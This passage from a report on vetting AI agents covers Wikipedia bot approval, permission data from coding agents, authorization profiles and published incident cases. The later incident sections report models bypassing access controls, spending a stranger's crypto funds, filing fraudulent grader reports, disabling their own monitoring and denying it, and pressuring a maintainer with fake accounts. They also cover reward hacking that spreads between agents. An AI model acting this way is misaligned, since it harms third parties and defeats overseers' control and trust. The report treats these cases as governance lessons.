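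A member of the group then usually allows a short trial and sets its limits. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes. The bot has to run slowly enough for other people to review its work.

The log *Bots/Requests for approval/CopyPatrolBot* (2024) shows that a trial needs someone to follow it up. On March 13, 2024, a reviewer called Primefac allowed a 30-day trial of the bot, which was operated by an editor called JJMC89, and asked for a report at the end. The next entry in the thread is from April 30, more than two weeks after the trial should have ended, when Primefac posted a notice asking for the operator's attention. An organization that gives an agent a trial permission should decide in advance who will report on it and whether the permission lapses if nobody does.

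The group can decline a request if the operator hasn't shown that the community wants the task done. It can also decide without a trial, approving simple tasks from trusted operators and rejecting tasks of a kind it has often refused. It archives closed requests, so anyone could count the approvals and refusals. Hospital AI committees rarely publish enough for an outsider to do that.

An approved bot edits from its own account, usually with a name ending in "Bot", and its user page identifies the operator's account. The operator may be known only by a pseudonym, but other editors know whom to contact, and the operator must repair any damage. The account also gets a "bot" flag, which hides its edits from the default list of recent changes. This keeps routine edits from filling the list, but fewer people see what the bot does. Geiger and Halfaker note that some approval groups deliberately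 leave the flag off.

The group was once open to any editor who had run or written bots, had programming experience and understood the rules. According to *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, that experiment ended after a self-nominated member hastily approved a bot that broke the policy. Candidates now go through a week of public discussion.

### When a change needs a new decision

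The policy gives unusually concrete examples of how far an approval stretches.

| Change to an approved bot | New request needed? |
|---|---|
| Fix a fault in how it does its task | Usually not |
| Archive a project's discussions after a different number of days | No |
| Archive another project's discussions too | Probably, though approval may be quick |
| Remove deleted files from articles, as well as deleted categories | Yes |

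A company could write a similar list for its agents. An agent that sends reminders to the sales team might need a quick review before it sends them to the finance team, and a full review before it sends them to customers. But the rule about small fixes suits ordinary bots better than AI agents. A bot's operator generally knows what a code fix will change, whereas a vendor's new language model may change how an agent does every task.

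Under the policy, a bot should also generally make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. A bot can have an administrator's powers, such as blocking users, only if its operator is already an administrator. If the operator loses those powers, the bot normally loses them at the same time. Organizations could adopt this rule about powers almost unchanged, so that nobody can use an agent to do what they aren't allowed to do themselves.

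### Stopping a bot

Many bots have a stop button on their user page. If there isn't one, or if the matter is urgent, an editor can ask for a block. Any administrator may block a bot that is malfunctioning, has no approval or is operating outside its approved task, without waiting for the Bot Approvals Group.

Editors can also request a review of an approved bot, which may then lose its approval or face new conditions. Approvals expire if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years. An organization could use a much shorter period for agents, since an unused permission brings no benefit and can still be misused.

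Mistakes on Wikipedia are also easy to undo, because the site keeps earlier versions of each page and other editors can restore them. An agent's mistakes would be harder to undo with most of the permissions an organization might give it.

### Whether approved bots fight each other

The 2017 study *Even Good Bots Fight* attracted wide press coverage by claiming that Wikipedia's bots were often in conflict. It counted a conflict whenever one bot undid another's edit. By that measure, Addbot's cleanup would have counted as one of the worst conflicts in Wikipedia's history.

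Geiger and Halfaker checked the claim with a larger dataset. They found 924,945 cases from 2001 through 2016, across seven language versions of Wikipedia, in which one bot had undone another's edit. About 562,000 of these were on articles. They studied individual cases in detail, then sorted the rest using the short notes that bots leave with their edits.

Nearly 96 percent of the cases on articles came from two kinds of routine maintenance: repairing redirects and managing links between languages. Suppose an editor renames an article and a bot updates the pages that point to it. Months later, someone changes the name back and another bot restores the old links. The second bot has undone the first one's work, but both worked as intended. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5 percent of the cases on articles, and at most 4 percent, were real conflicts.

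Some real conflicts lasted a long time. Two bots that wrote a link differently undid each other's edits 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed.

In July 2016, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II undid each other's edits 396 times on 15 pages. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies of dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. Its notes still described each edit as rescuing a source. When editors complained, the developer quickly turned it off and fixed it. Reviewers who rely on an AI agent's own summaries could be misled in the same way, so they need to check what the agent changed.

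The study is good evidence that approved bots seldom fight, but weaker evidence that approval is the reason, because it didn't compare Wikipedia with a similar site that lets bots run freely. It also didn't count the mistakes bots make on their own. Both researchers were longtime Wikipedia contributors who had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site. This experience helped them interpret the records but may have made them sympathetic to the system. They published their data and code so that others could check their work.

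### New rules for language models

Long before chatbots, Wikipedia's bot policy kept unsupervised bots away from most work that needs judgment. Even correcting spelling is normally off limits, because a bot can't reliably tell when an odd spelling is right. The community can make exceptions, such as letting bots undo vandalism if editors have accepted the rate at which the bots will remove good edits by mistake. The policy would probably have ruled out an AI agent that wrote articles by itself.

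Most AI text reached Wikipedia another way, when people pasted it in from their own accounts. Editors tightened the rules in three steps.

In August 2025, Wikipedia editors agreed that administrators could delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the rule covers pages with faults that any reasonable human review would have removed, such as references that don't exist or remarks addressed to the chatbot's user. An administrator can therefore delete a page on evidence that nobody checked it, without having to decide whether a well-written paragraph came from a machine.

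That November, Wikipedia editors adopted a guideline against using language models to create new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). On March 20, 2026, they prohibited using the models to generate or rewrite any article content. The stated reason, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, is that such text often violates core content policies. The new rule has two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's suggestions for improving their own writing after reviewing them, and they may use a model to help translate an article from another Wikipedia.

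Ellia Lebleu, a volunteer who edits as Chaotic Enby, proposed the March rule. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and an overwhelming majority supported the rule. Anyone could have joined, but those who did were a tiny share of the people the rule binds. David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the rule wasn't strict enough.

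Reviewers' lack of time was a large part of the problem. Administrators were receiving more and more reports about language models, and one editor told 404 Media that editors were "being overwhelmed". A volunteer may need an hour to check the sources of an article that a person can generate in seconds.

Information Age pointed out that the rule did not explain how editors would enforce it. In practice, enforcement relies on volunteers who recognize the signs of AI writing, along with some software. Since September 24, 2026, the English Wikipedia's editing page has warned people who paste in text that carries hidden traces of a popular chatbot. This will catch careless users more often than determined ones. Editors also have to keep changing their detection methods, as Lebleu discussed with IBTimes UK in *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

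AI can still help without editing articles. One editor had a model check each day's featured article for mistakes, and it flagged 56 possible ones in a month. Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, said in June 2026 that agents might alert editors to news they would otherwise miss. But he would not let an agent edit directly, "because you can't really trust it enough" (AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*).

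### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting. It also created several articles, including a competent one about Long Bets. Volunteers who check new articles recognized the style and flagged the account on March 6. The account then disclosed that it was an AI agent, and an editor blocked it, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

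The agent had no approval. In blog posts quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it wrote that it had chosen the topics itself. An operator who wanted approval would have struggled to write a request for that, because reviewers cannot test a task like "improve articles that seem interesting" in a trial.

Some editors argued that existing rules already covered agents like this one. Others replied that those rules were aimed at fast, high-volume editing, while an agent can work at a human pace. The bot policy supports the first group, since it requires approval for automated edits at any speed. But the second group had identified why the agent was hard to catch. Editors may not notice a bot that makes five edits an hour rather than hundreds.

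TomWikiAssist also complained about the editors who had investigated it, and it posted what it said was its operator's full name. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing editors' identities, and nobody could tell at first whether the name was correct. The usual process avoids this problem by putting the operator's account on record before the bot starts. Gizmodo reports that the operator later called the ban an "overreaction" and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. The complaints may therefore have been partly his idea.

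On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had changed a range of articles, ignored warnings, and connected through home internet addresses, which made its origin harder to trace. Administrators blocked it too.

### A chat network's ban

Libera.Chat, a chat network where many open-source projects hold their discussions, bans agent software that can theoretically "wander". Its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that the meeting reaffirmed the ban because agents had already caused trouble for administrators. Those present agreed to revisit the policy on language models in January 2027.

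This means reviewers don't have to predict how each agent will behave. It also excludes agents that would never have strayed from their tasks. Wikipedia's approach can admit more software, but volunteers have to examine every task.

### Agents that never applied

On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI was running. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that almost all were tests on pages that general readers don't see. A few, which were more worrying, appeared to be attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites, according to Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026).

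The agents also made millions of requests for information, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no evidence that they had stolen data or used its sites to coordinate. It complained that finding the agents and cleaning up after them took a lot of work, and asked AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify.

English Wikipedia allows a very small number of test edits without approval, so an honest developer could have tested a bot there. But approval works only for operators who request it. Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and its editors often learn about an unapproved agent only after it has made edits. A company can do better on its own systems by withholding an agent's login until someone has approved its task and agreed to take responsibility for it.

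## Usage data, surveys and incidents from organizations that deploy AI agents

Wikipedia's volunteers approve a bot for one task that its operator has described in advance. Employees more often grant permissions to an AI agent through its settings while doing other work, and often nobody else reviews the choice. The most detailed records of these choices come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, so most of the numbers describe programmers, who understand software better than the average employee.

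### How people grant permissions today

When a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in a company's website, the agent has to read files, change some and run commands to test the repair.

Claude Code originally used per-action prompts by default, stopping before each change or command to ask the programmer to approve it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that clicking through these prompts leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

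Programmers can reduce the number of permission prompts by clicking "don't ask again" or by writing a rule that lets one type of command run without approval. Some of these rules allow much more than they appear to. A rule that allows any command in the programming language Python allows almost everything, because the agent can write a Python program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

In an automatic check, a second program examines each action and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive, or reach outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

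With role-based access, the organization gives the agent's account a role that determines which systems the account can reach and what it can do there. This helps only if the role is narrow. At Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account. An automatic check caught the mismatch, but a busy person who saw a request about billing access might have approved it.

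Programmers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its tools can't do much harm, but someone has to reconfigure the sandbox for each new capability.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes the company's automatic monitor, which examines an agent's reasoning and actions after the fact and can stop a conversation if it finds a possible problem. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and raise false alarms, and still advises human approval for consequential actions.

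Vendors strongly influence which method an organization uses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would use the automatic check from August 14. Anyone who had already chosen a default kept it, and administrators could set one for their whole organization. Teams that had never chosen got Anthropic's default, much as schools got Google's chatbot when an administrator missed the announcement. Companies on enterprise plans will get an email before their default changes. Garner Health's administrators turned on auto mode for all 550 employees without waiting for the default to change.

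### Who decides in practice

Programmers' settings show how much individuals decide for themselves. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent had a rule for a whole programming language, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing every command. If these are all shares of active users, as they seem to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad.

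The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

The figures don't show how many of these programmers had their employer's permission, or how many were working on their own projects. But an organization that approved an agent on the understanding that a person would review every command should check its employees' settings, because an employee may have turned off that review months ago.

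The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) reports that organizations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be allowed to do in a particular workflow. This finding comes from workshops, working group meetings and interviews, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Many participants came from companies that sell AI or advise on it, and they may know more about agents than a typical employer does.

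### How autonomy changes with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent among users with about 10 sessions.

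These two trends may have the same cause. Users who approve every command have little reason to interrupt, because they can reject the next command instead. Once they stop approving commands, they have to interrupt to stop a mistake. Experienced users may therefore be moving from approving each command in advance to looser supervision, in which they watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes how small the rise in interruptions was compared with the extra freedom.

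Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as a sign of steadily growing trust. It also acknowledges a simpler explanation, that people who always wanted fewer prompts needed time to find the setting. Another possibility is that users who had a bad experience with the agent gave up long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

In the study, the median turn (the time an agent works before it stops) lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns grew quickly. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

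Anthropic concluded that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. According to The Decoder, the company cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But the estimate is for a 50 percent success rate. A company might reasonably refuse to let an agent run its payroll unsupervised if the agent fails half the time, so some of people's caution may be good judgment. Models have also improved since Anthropic's study, so that caution may be less justified now.

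### How carefully people read prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they have stopped reading them, because most commands are routine and safe. But when Claude presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. They can evidently be critical when they have something substantial to judge and are asked once instead of many times.

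Organizations that rely on approval before use could, for example, have a person approve an agent's plan to contact 40 customers, including the message and the list of recipients, instead of 40 separate emails. The software would then have to make sure the agent kept to the plan.

Anthropic directly tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

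Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused a dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Testers also refused less often as a session went on, from about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

In this experiment, adding a human reviewer to auto mode would hardly have helped. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 and still missed 110.

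The result probably exaggerates how careless people are at work. The testers weren't risking their own code, and participants in a paid study may want to finish quickly. The dangerous commands were also obvious, which made them easier for an automatic check to catch. Software would have more trouble recognizing a command that is harmful only because of a promise the company made to a client last week. Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product. But the testers missed so many dangerous commands that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

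Permission prompts can also lead people to bypass checks. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to do this. Since mid-May, auto mode's automatic check has blocked something in about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions. Some doctors in the North Carolina antibiotic trial also bypassed a check, choosing a different drug to avoid the reviewer.

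### Other tests of automatic checks

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model assessed how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions that used manual approval and 2.4 percent of those that used auto mode.

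This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The analysis also included only sessions that the safety systems flagged.

Two outside companies tried to defeat the check. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened auto mode against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it again on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the proportion of attacks that got through fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic notes that Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use should differ.

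Trajectory Labs tested AI agents against instructions that attackers hide in web pages or files, running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Claude models with no permission checks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so nearly all the protection came from the models themselves. A check made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when it had full access and 5.83 percent with OpenAI's automatic review. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI has since updated its review.

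Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Given the experiment, the reviewer should look at a few such changes while alert, not after a long run of routine prompts.

### An authorization profile for each agent

Permission settings don't specify who should decide or what evidence they need. In May 2026, the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Capgemini tried to address this with the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written record of what one agent may do in one workflow. An organization that uses the same agent for two jobs needs two profiles.

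The profile has seven sections. The table applies them to a hypothetical agent that reminds customers about unpaid invoices.

| Section | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose, its limits and a named owner | Remind customers, but never negotiate |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and countries | Invoice records and email for domestic customers |
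| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do alone, with approval or not at all | Send a first reminder alone, send a final notice with approval, never change an invoice |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of holding the agent to those limits | An account that cannot write to the invoice system |
| E. Evidence and promotion gates | Tests for release, and for any later increase in authority | No wrong recipients in 500 test cases |
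| F. Monitoring, incidents and changes | Logs, problems and every significant change | A record of each complaint and its cause |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | Who approved the agent and when they will decide again | A review every six months or after a new tool |

The vetting group decides on permissions in Section C. The World Economic Forum asks organizations to list every consequential event, meaning anything the agent does that could have a significant legal, financial, security or similar effect. For each event, the profile records why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, who must approve it and where to escalate problems. An organization can also cap the agent's spending, including its running costs, because an agent that repeats the same step all night can produce a large bill.

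The organization completes the profile in three phases. During design, it writes sections A to C and plans the controls and tests. The deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results, and a separate risk owner must both approve the draft. In the second phase, engineers build the controls and try the agent in a sandbox that resembles the real workplace. They also check that staff can pause the agent, revoke its access and undo its work. The agent goes live only in the third phase, with conservative permissions.

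The last phase continues as long as the agent runs. Staff watch for changes in its behavior, investigate incidents and repeat the original tests at intervals. A new tool, a wider scope or a serious incident requires a new decision. The agent gains authority only if it passes the promotion gate the organization wrote down earlier. When the organization retires an agent, it removes the agent's credentials and assigns its work to someone else.

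Much of this resembles how a well-run drug committee works. The main difference is that a change to the agent can trigger a re-review, as well as a scheduled date. The Forum also lists replacing the underlying model among the changes that staff should assess against the existing authorization.

The profile also covers agents that delegate work. An agent that receives a task may use only the permissions it shares with the agent that assigned the task. For instance, an invoice agent that can't make payments couldn't get around that limit by asking a payment agent to make one. The software would have to enforce this rule, because instructions alone wouldn't stop the payment agent.

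Employees can now build agents without asking anyone, and the Forum doesn't want a full profile for every experiment. It says an agent should enter the formal process when it connects to company systems, works across teams or does something consequential. This threshold is sensible, but somebody has to recognize when an agent crosses it, and the employee who built the agent may not notice.

Because human supervisors get tired and start deferring to the agent, the Forum recommends rotating approvers and regularly giving them cases with known answers. An organization could easily test its reviewers this way by slipping an occasional bad request into the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many reviewers refuse it.

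Ordinary staff have less power under this scheme than members of an Amish church or a drug committee. The Forum wants users and supervisors involved from the start, but the deployment owner and the risk owner give the approval. Nobody represents the colleague whose email the agent will read. An organization could fix this by also requiring sign-off from such a colleague.

The scheme also has no record of results. The Forum says the scheme should bring faster deployment, lower risk and more consistent decisions, but does not compare organizations that use it with those that don't. A small company might find the paperwork excessive for an agent that books meeting rooms, though the Forum says the level of detail in the paperwork should depend on the risk.

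### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), calls it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following the framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers both agents that an organization builds and those from outside vendors.

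Under the framework, organizations should assess and limit an agent's risks before deploying it. The framework also recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, human audits and automated monitoring. This combines approval before use with review after use, as Tamma and colleagues recommended for hospitals that have the resources for both.

In May 2026, Singapore updated its governance framework for AI agents, adding advice on systems with several agents, agents from third parties, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the update also added examples from real companies, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, whose engineers use a coding agent called CodeBuddy. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, CodeBuddy can plan,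 write, test and deploy code by itself, so Tencent's engineers have to work out how to keep human oversight meaningful. Examples like this show that a company has found the guidance workable, but companies are unlikely to volunteer their failures for a government publication.

### What an incident report needs to say

When an agent does something harmful, an organization that vets agents will want to know whether a reviewer could have prevented it, which depends on what the agent had permission to do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving investigators activity logs, documentation of the system and its access, and information about the agent's tools. It distinguishes three causes of incidents: the system itself, its surroundings (such as an attacker's hidden instructions), and errors of understanding, such as misreading a request.

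METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades cases by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop them, but METR warns that some are hard to grade because public information is limited. The report relies mainly on what companies and others have disclosed, so it can't rule out much worse incidents that nobody reported or noticed.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI has published the largest set of incidents from one company. It set up a disclosure page after the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September it released six cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16 the page listed 19. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI learned of or disclosed them only months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

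The cases Forlini describes in detail happened while OpenAI was developing or testing its models, not while customers were using them. They still show what an agent may do with access that seemed harmless when somebody granted it.

In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model working on a research task requested data from a government statistics website, which blocked the request. The model then bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning, but the model went ahead.

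OpenAI had evidently allowed the model to use the live internet, but not to break into anything. A reviewer could hardly have predicted this website, but could have asked whether the task needed the live internet, or whether a list of approved sites or a stored copy of the data would do. OpenAI later blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which suggests that at least some of the work could proceed without it.

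Review after use also failed at first. OpenAI had another model grade the responses, and it marked some correct and others incorrect instead of consistently flagging the break-in. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that when grading rewards a model for successful cheating during training, the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

In another case, on June 26, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the funds to complete a task. Its reasoning included doubts about permission but ended with the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because anybody could have taken them. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

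Nobody had given this model permission to spend money. It could spend only because it found someone else's wallet, so a list of its approved tools would not have revealed the danger. Reviewers could have noticed that, in general, a model with enough internet access to make payments can spend money as soon as it finds a way to pay. A technical block on payments would have been safer than relying on the model not having a wallet.

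In the other critical case, a model that was looking up public data for a dashboard ended up accessing and changing internal systems. The gap between the access the task required and the access the model had was unusually wide, since looking up data requires only read permission. A reviewer who compared the two might have noticed that the model could reach and change internal systems.

In the most recent case, on October 6, one of the models OpenAI uses as graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. An organization that lets one agent check another should therefore vet the checking agent too, and have a person regularly compare its reports with the original records.

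OpenAI says it has since strengthened its security controls and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company reported later that month that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its internal safety monitoring, and that one of them then denied doing so.

### The British security test

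In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an evaluation that caused problems outside the test. The agents had to break into three connected, simulated networks and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI says the institute intended them to attack only those networks. The written task identified the networks and listed several systems as off limits. But the institute also gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it turned off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking.

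The institute identified 19 events, a different set from OpenAI's 19 cases. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. The institute reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

A reviewer could have spotted this risk from the plan alone. The agents had permission to hack, no safeguards and a connection to the real world, and only the wording of the task kept them inside the simulation. The institute could have supplied the tools in advance or limited downloads to a few sites. Either change would have made the test less realistic, so the reviewer would have had to weigh what the institute hoped to learn against the danger to strangers.

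The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would at work. The same doubt applies to any trial of an agent. An organization can reduce it by running a silent test on ordinary work, like Duke's, and by continuing to check the agent after the trial ends.

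### Cheating that spreads between agents

In all these cases, reviewers could examine one agent at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied what happens when agents see each other's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

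Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests to check its code. One test was faulty, so a correct solution would always fail it. Agents were told not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. It cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

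Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed the code teammates had submitted and labeled it accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. Most of the increase came from one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams given an empty record without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

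Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94 percent went on to cheat too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents often copied the cheat even after it was rejected. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer checked the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the record still showed other agents how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat there used one themselves.

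Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. A warning in the team chat brought cheating down to 20 percent when the cheat had no label, but 82 percent cheated despite the same warning when the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Three rounds after the first agent copied the cheating, 30 percent of agents were cheating. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 percent were.

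It is less clear how long the habit lasts. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. Starting a new conversation for each job might therefore be an easy precaution.

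About 80 percent of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the large total is weaker evidence about AI agents in general than it seems. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The experiments don't measure how often an agent at a real company would start the chain of cheating.

The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. An organization can't assume that a company's agents are safe in a team just because another version did well.

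Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. An organization could apply this to other shared records, though nobody has tested it there. Suppose several agents process expense claims and can read each other's finished work. If an automatic check accepts a claim with an invented receipt number, the other agents may learn that invented numbers pass. A reviewer who vetted each agent alone would not see this. The World Economic Forum advises organizations to authorize cooperating agents as a single system, which would at least lead them to test the agents with the shared record switched on.

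## Theory of what must hold for vetting to work on AI agents

A reviewer could hardly have predicted that an OpenAI model would spend money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, and the company found out too late to stop the payment. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem for technology in general in 1980.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because other technologies, jobs and habits have come to depend on the technology. Collingridge called this entrenchment. For example, Amish families in Lancaster disconnected their telephones in 1910,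 but later generations needed phones to run their businesses.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. If it couldn't, vetting would be pointless, because every review would come too early or too late. He advised people to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can find quickly and correct cheaply. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, object that people who took his criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether. That is less of a worry for a single permission, because an organization can grant it to one team for a month.

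*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews the decades since Collingridge wrote and finds the dilemma real but less disabling than it sounds. Societies have often managed risks well when the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. For example, regulators can predict what a new kind of factory will do to the air because they know its pollutants. Societies have had more trouble with technologies whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined. An agent with a web browser and instructions to "find ways to save money" is much harder to vet than one that issues refunds, because shops already know how to detect overpayments to customers.

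Collingridge's argument therefore favors a trial when an organization can find mistakes early and undo them easily. It favors refusal when even the first step is hard to reverse, for instance if a company would have to dismiss the staff who do the work now.

### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes a related argument about developing wild land. An owner can put off building but can't restore the land afterward, so waiting has an extra value if better information is on its way. Economists call this quasi-option value.

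Suppose a company is considering whether to let an agent permanently delete old customer records. Deleting them now would save $10,000 this year and another $10,000 next year. But there is a 20 percent chance that a lawsuit next year will require the records, in which case the company would lose $60,000 instead of saving the second $10,000. Deleting now is worth $6,000 on average ($10,000, plus 80 percent of $10,000, minus 20 percent of $60,000), which is better than keeping the records forever. But the company should wait a year, because by then it will know whether a lawsuit requires the records and can delete them only if none does. Waiting is worth 80 percent of $10,000, or $8,000 on average.

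The result depends on the numbers. If deletion saved $15,000 this year, deleting now would be worth $11,000 and the company should go ahead. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress that Arrow and Fisher never said people should avoid every irreversible action. The value of waiting is one consideration to weigh against the others.

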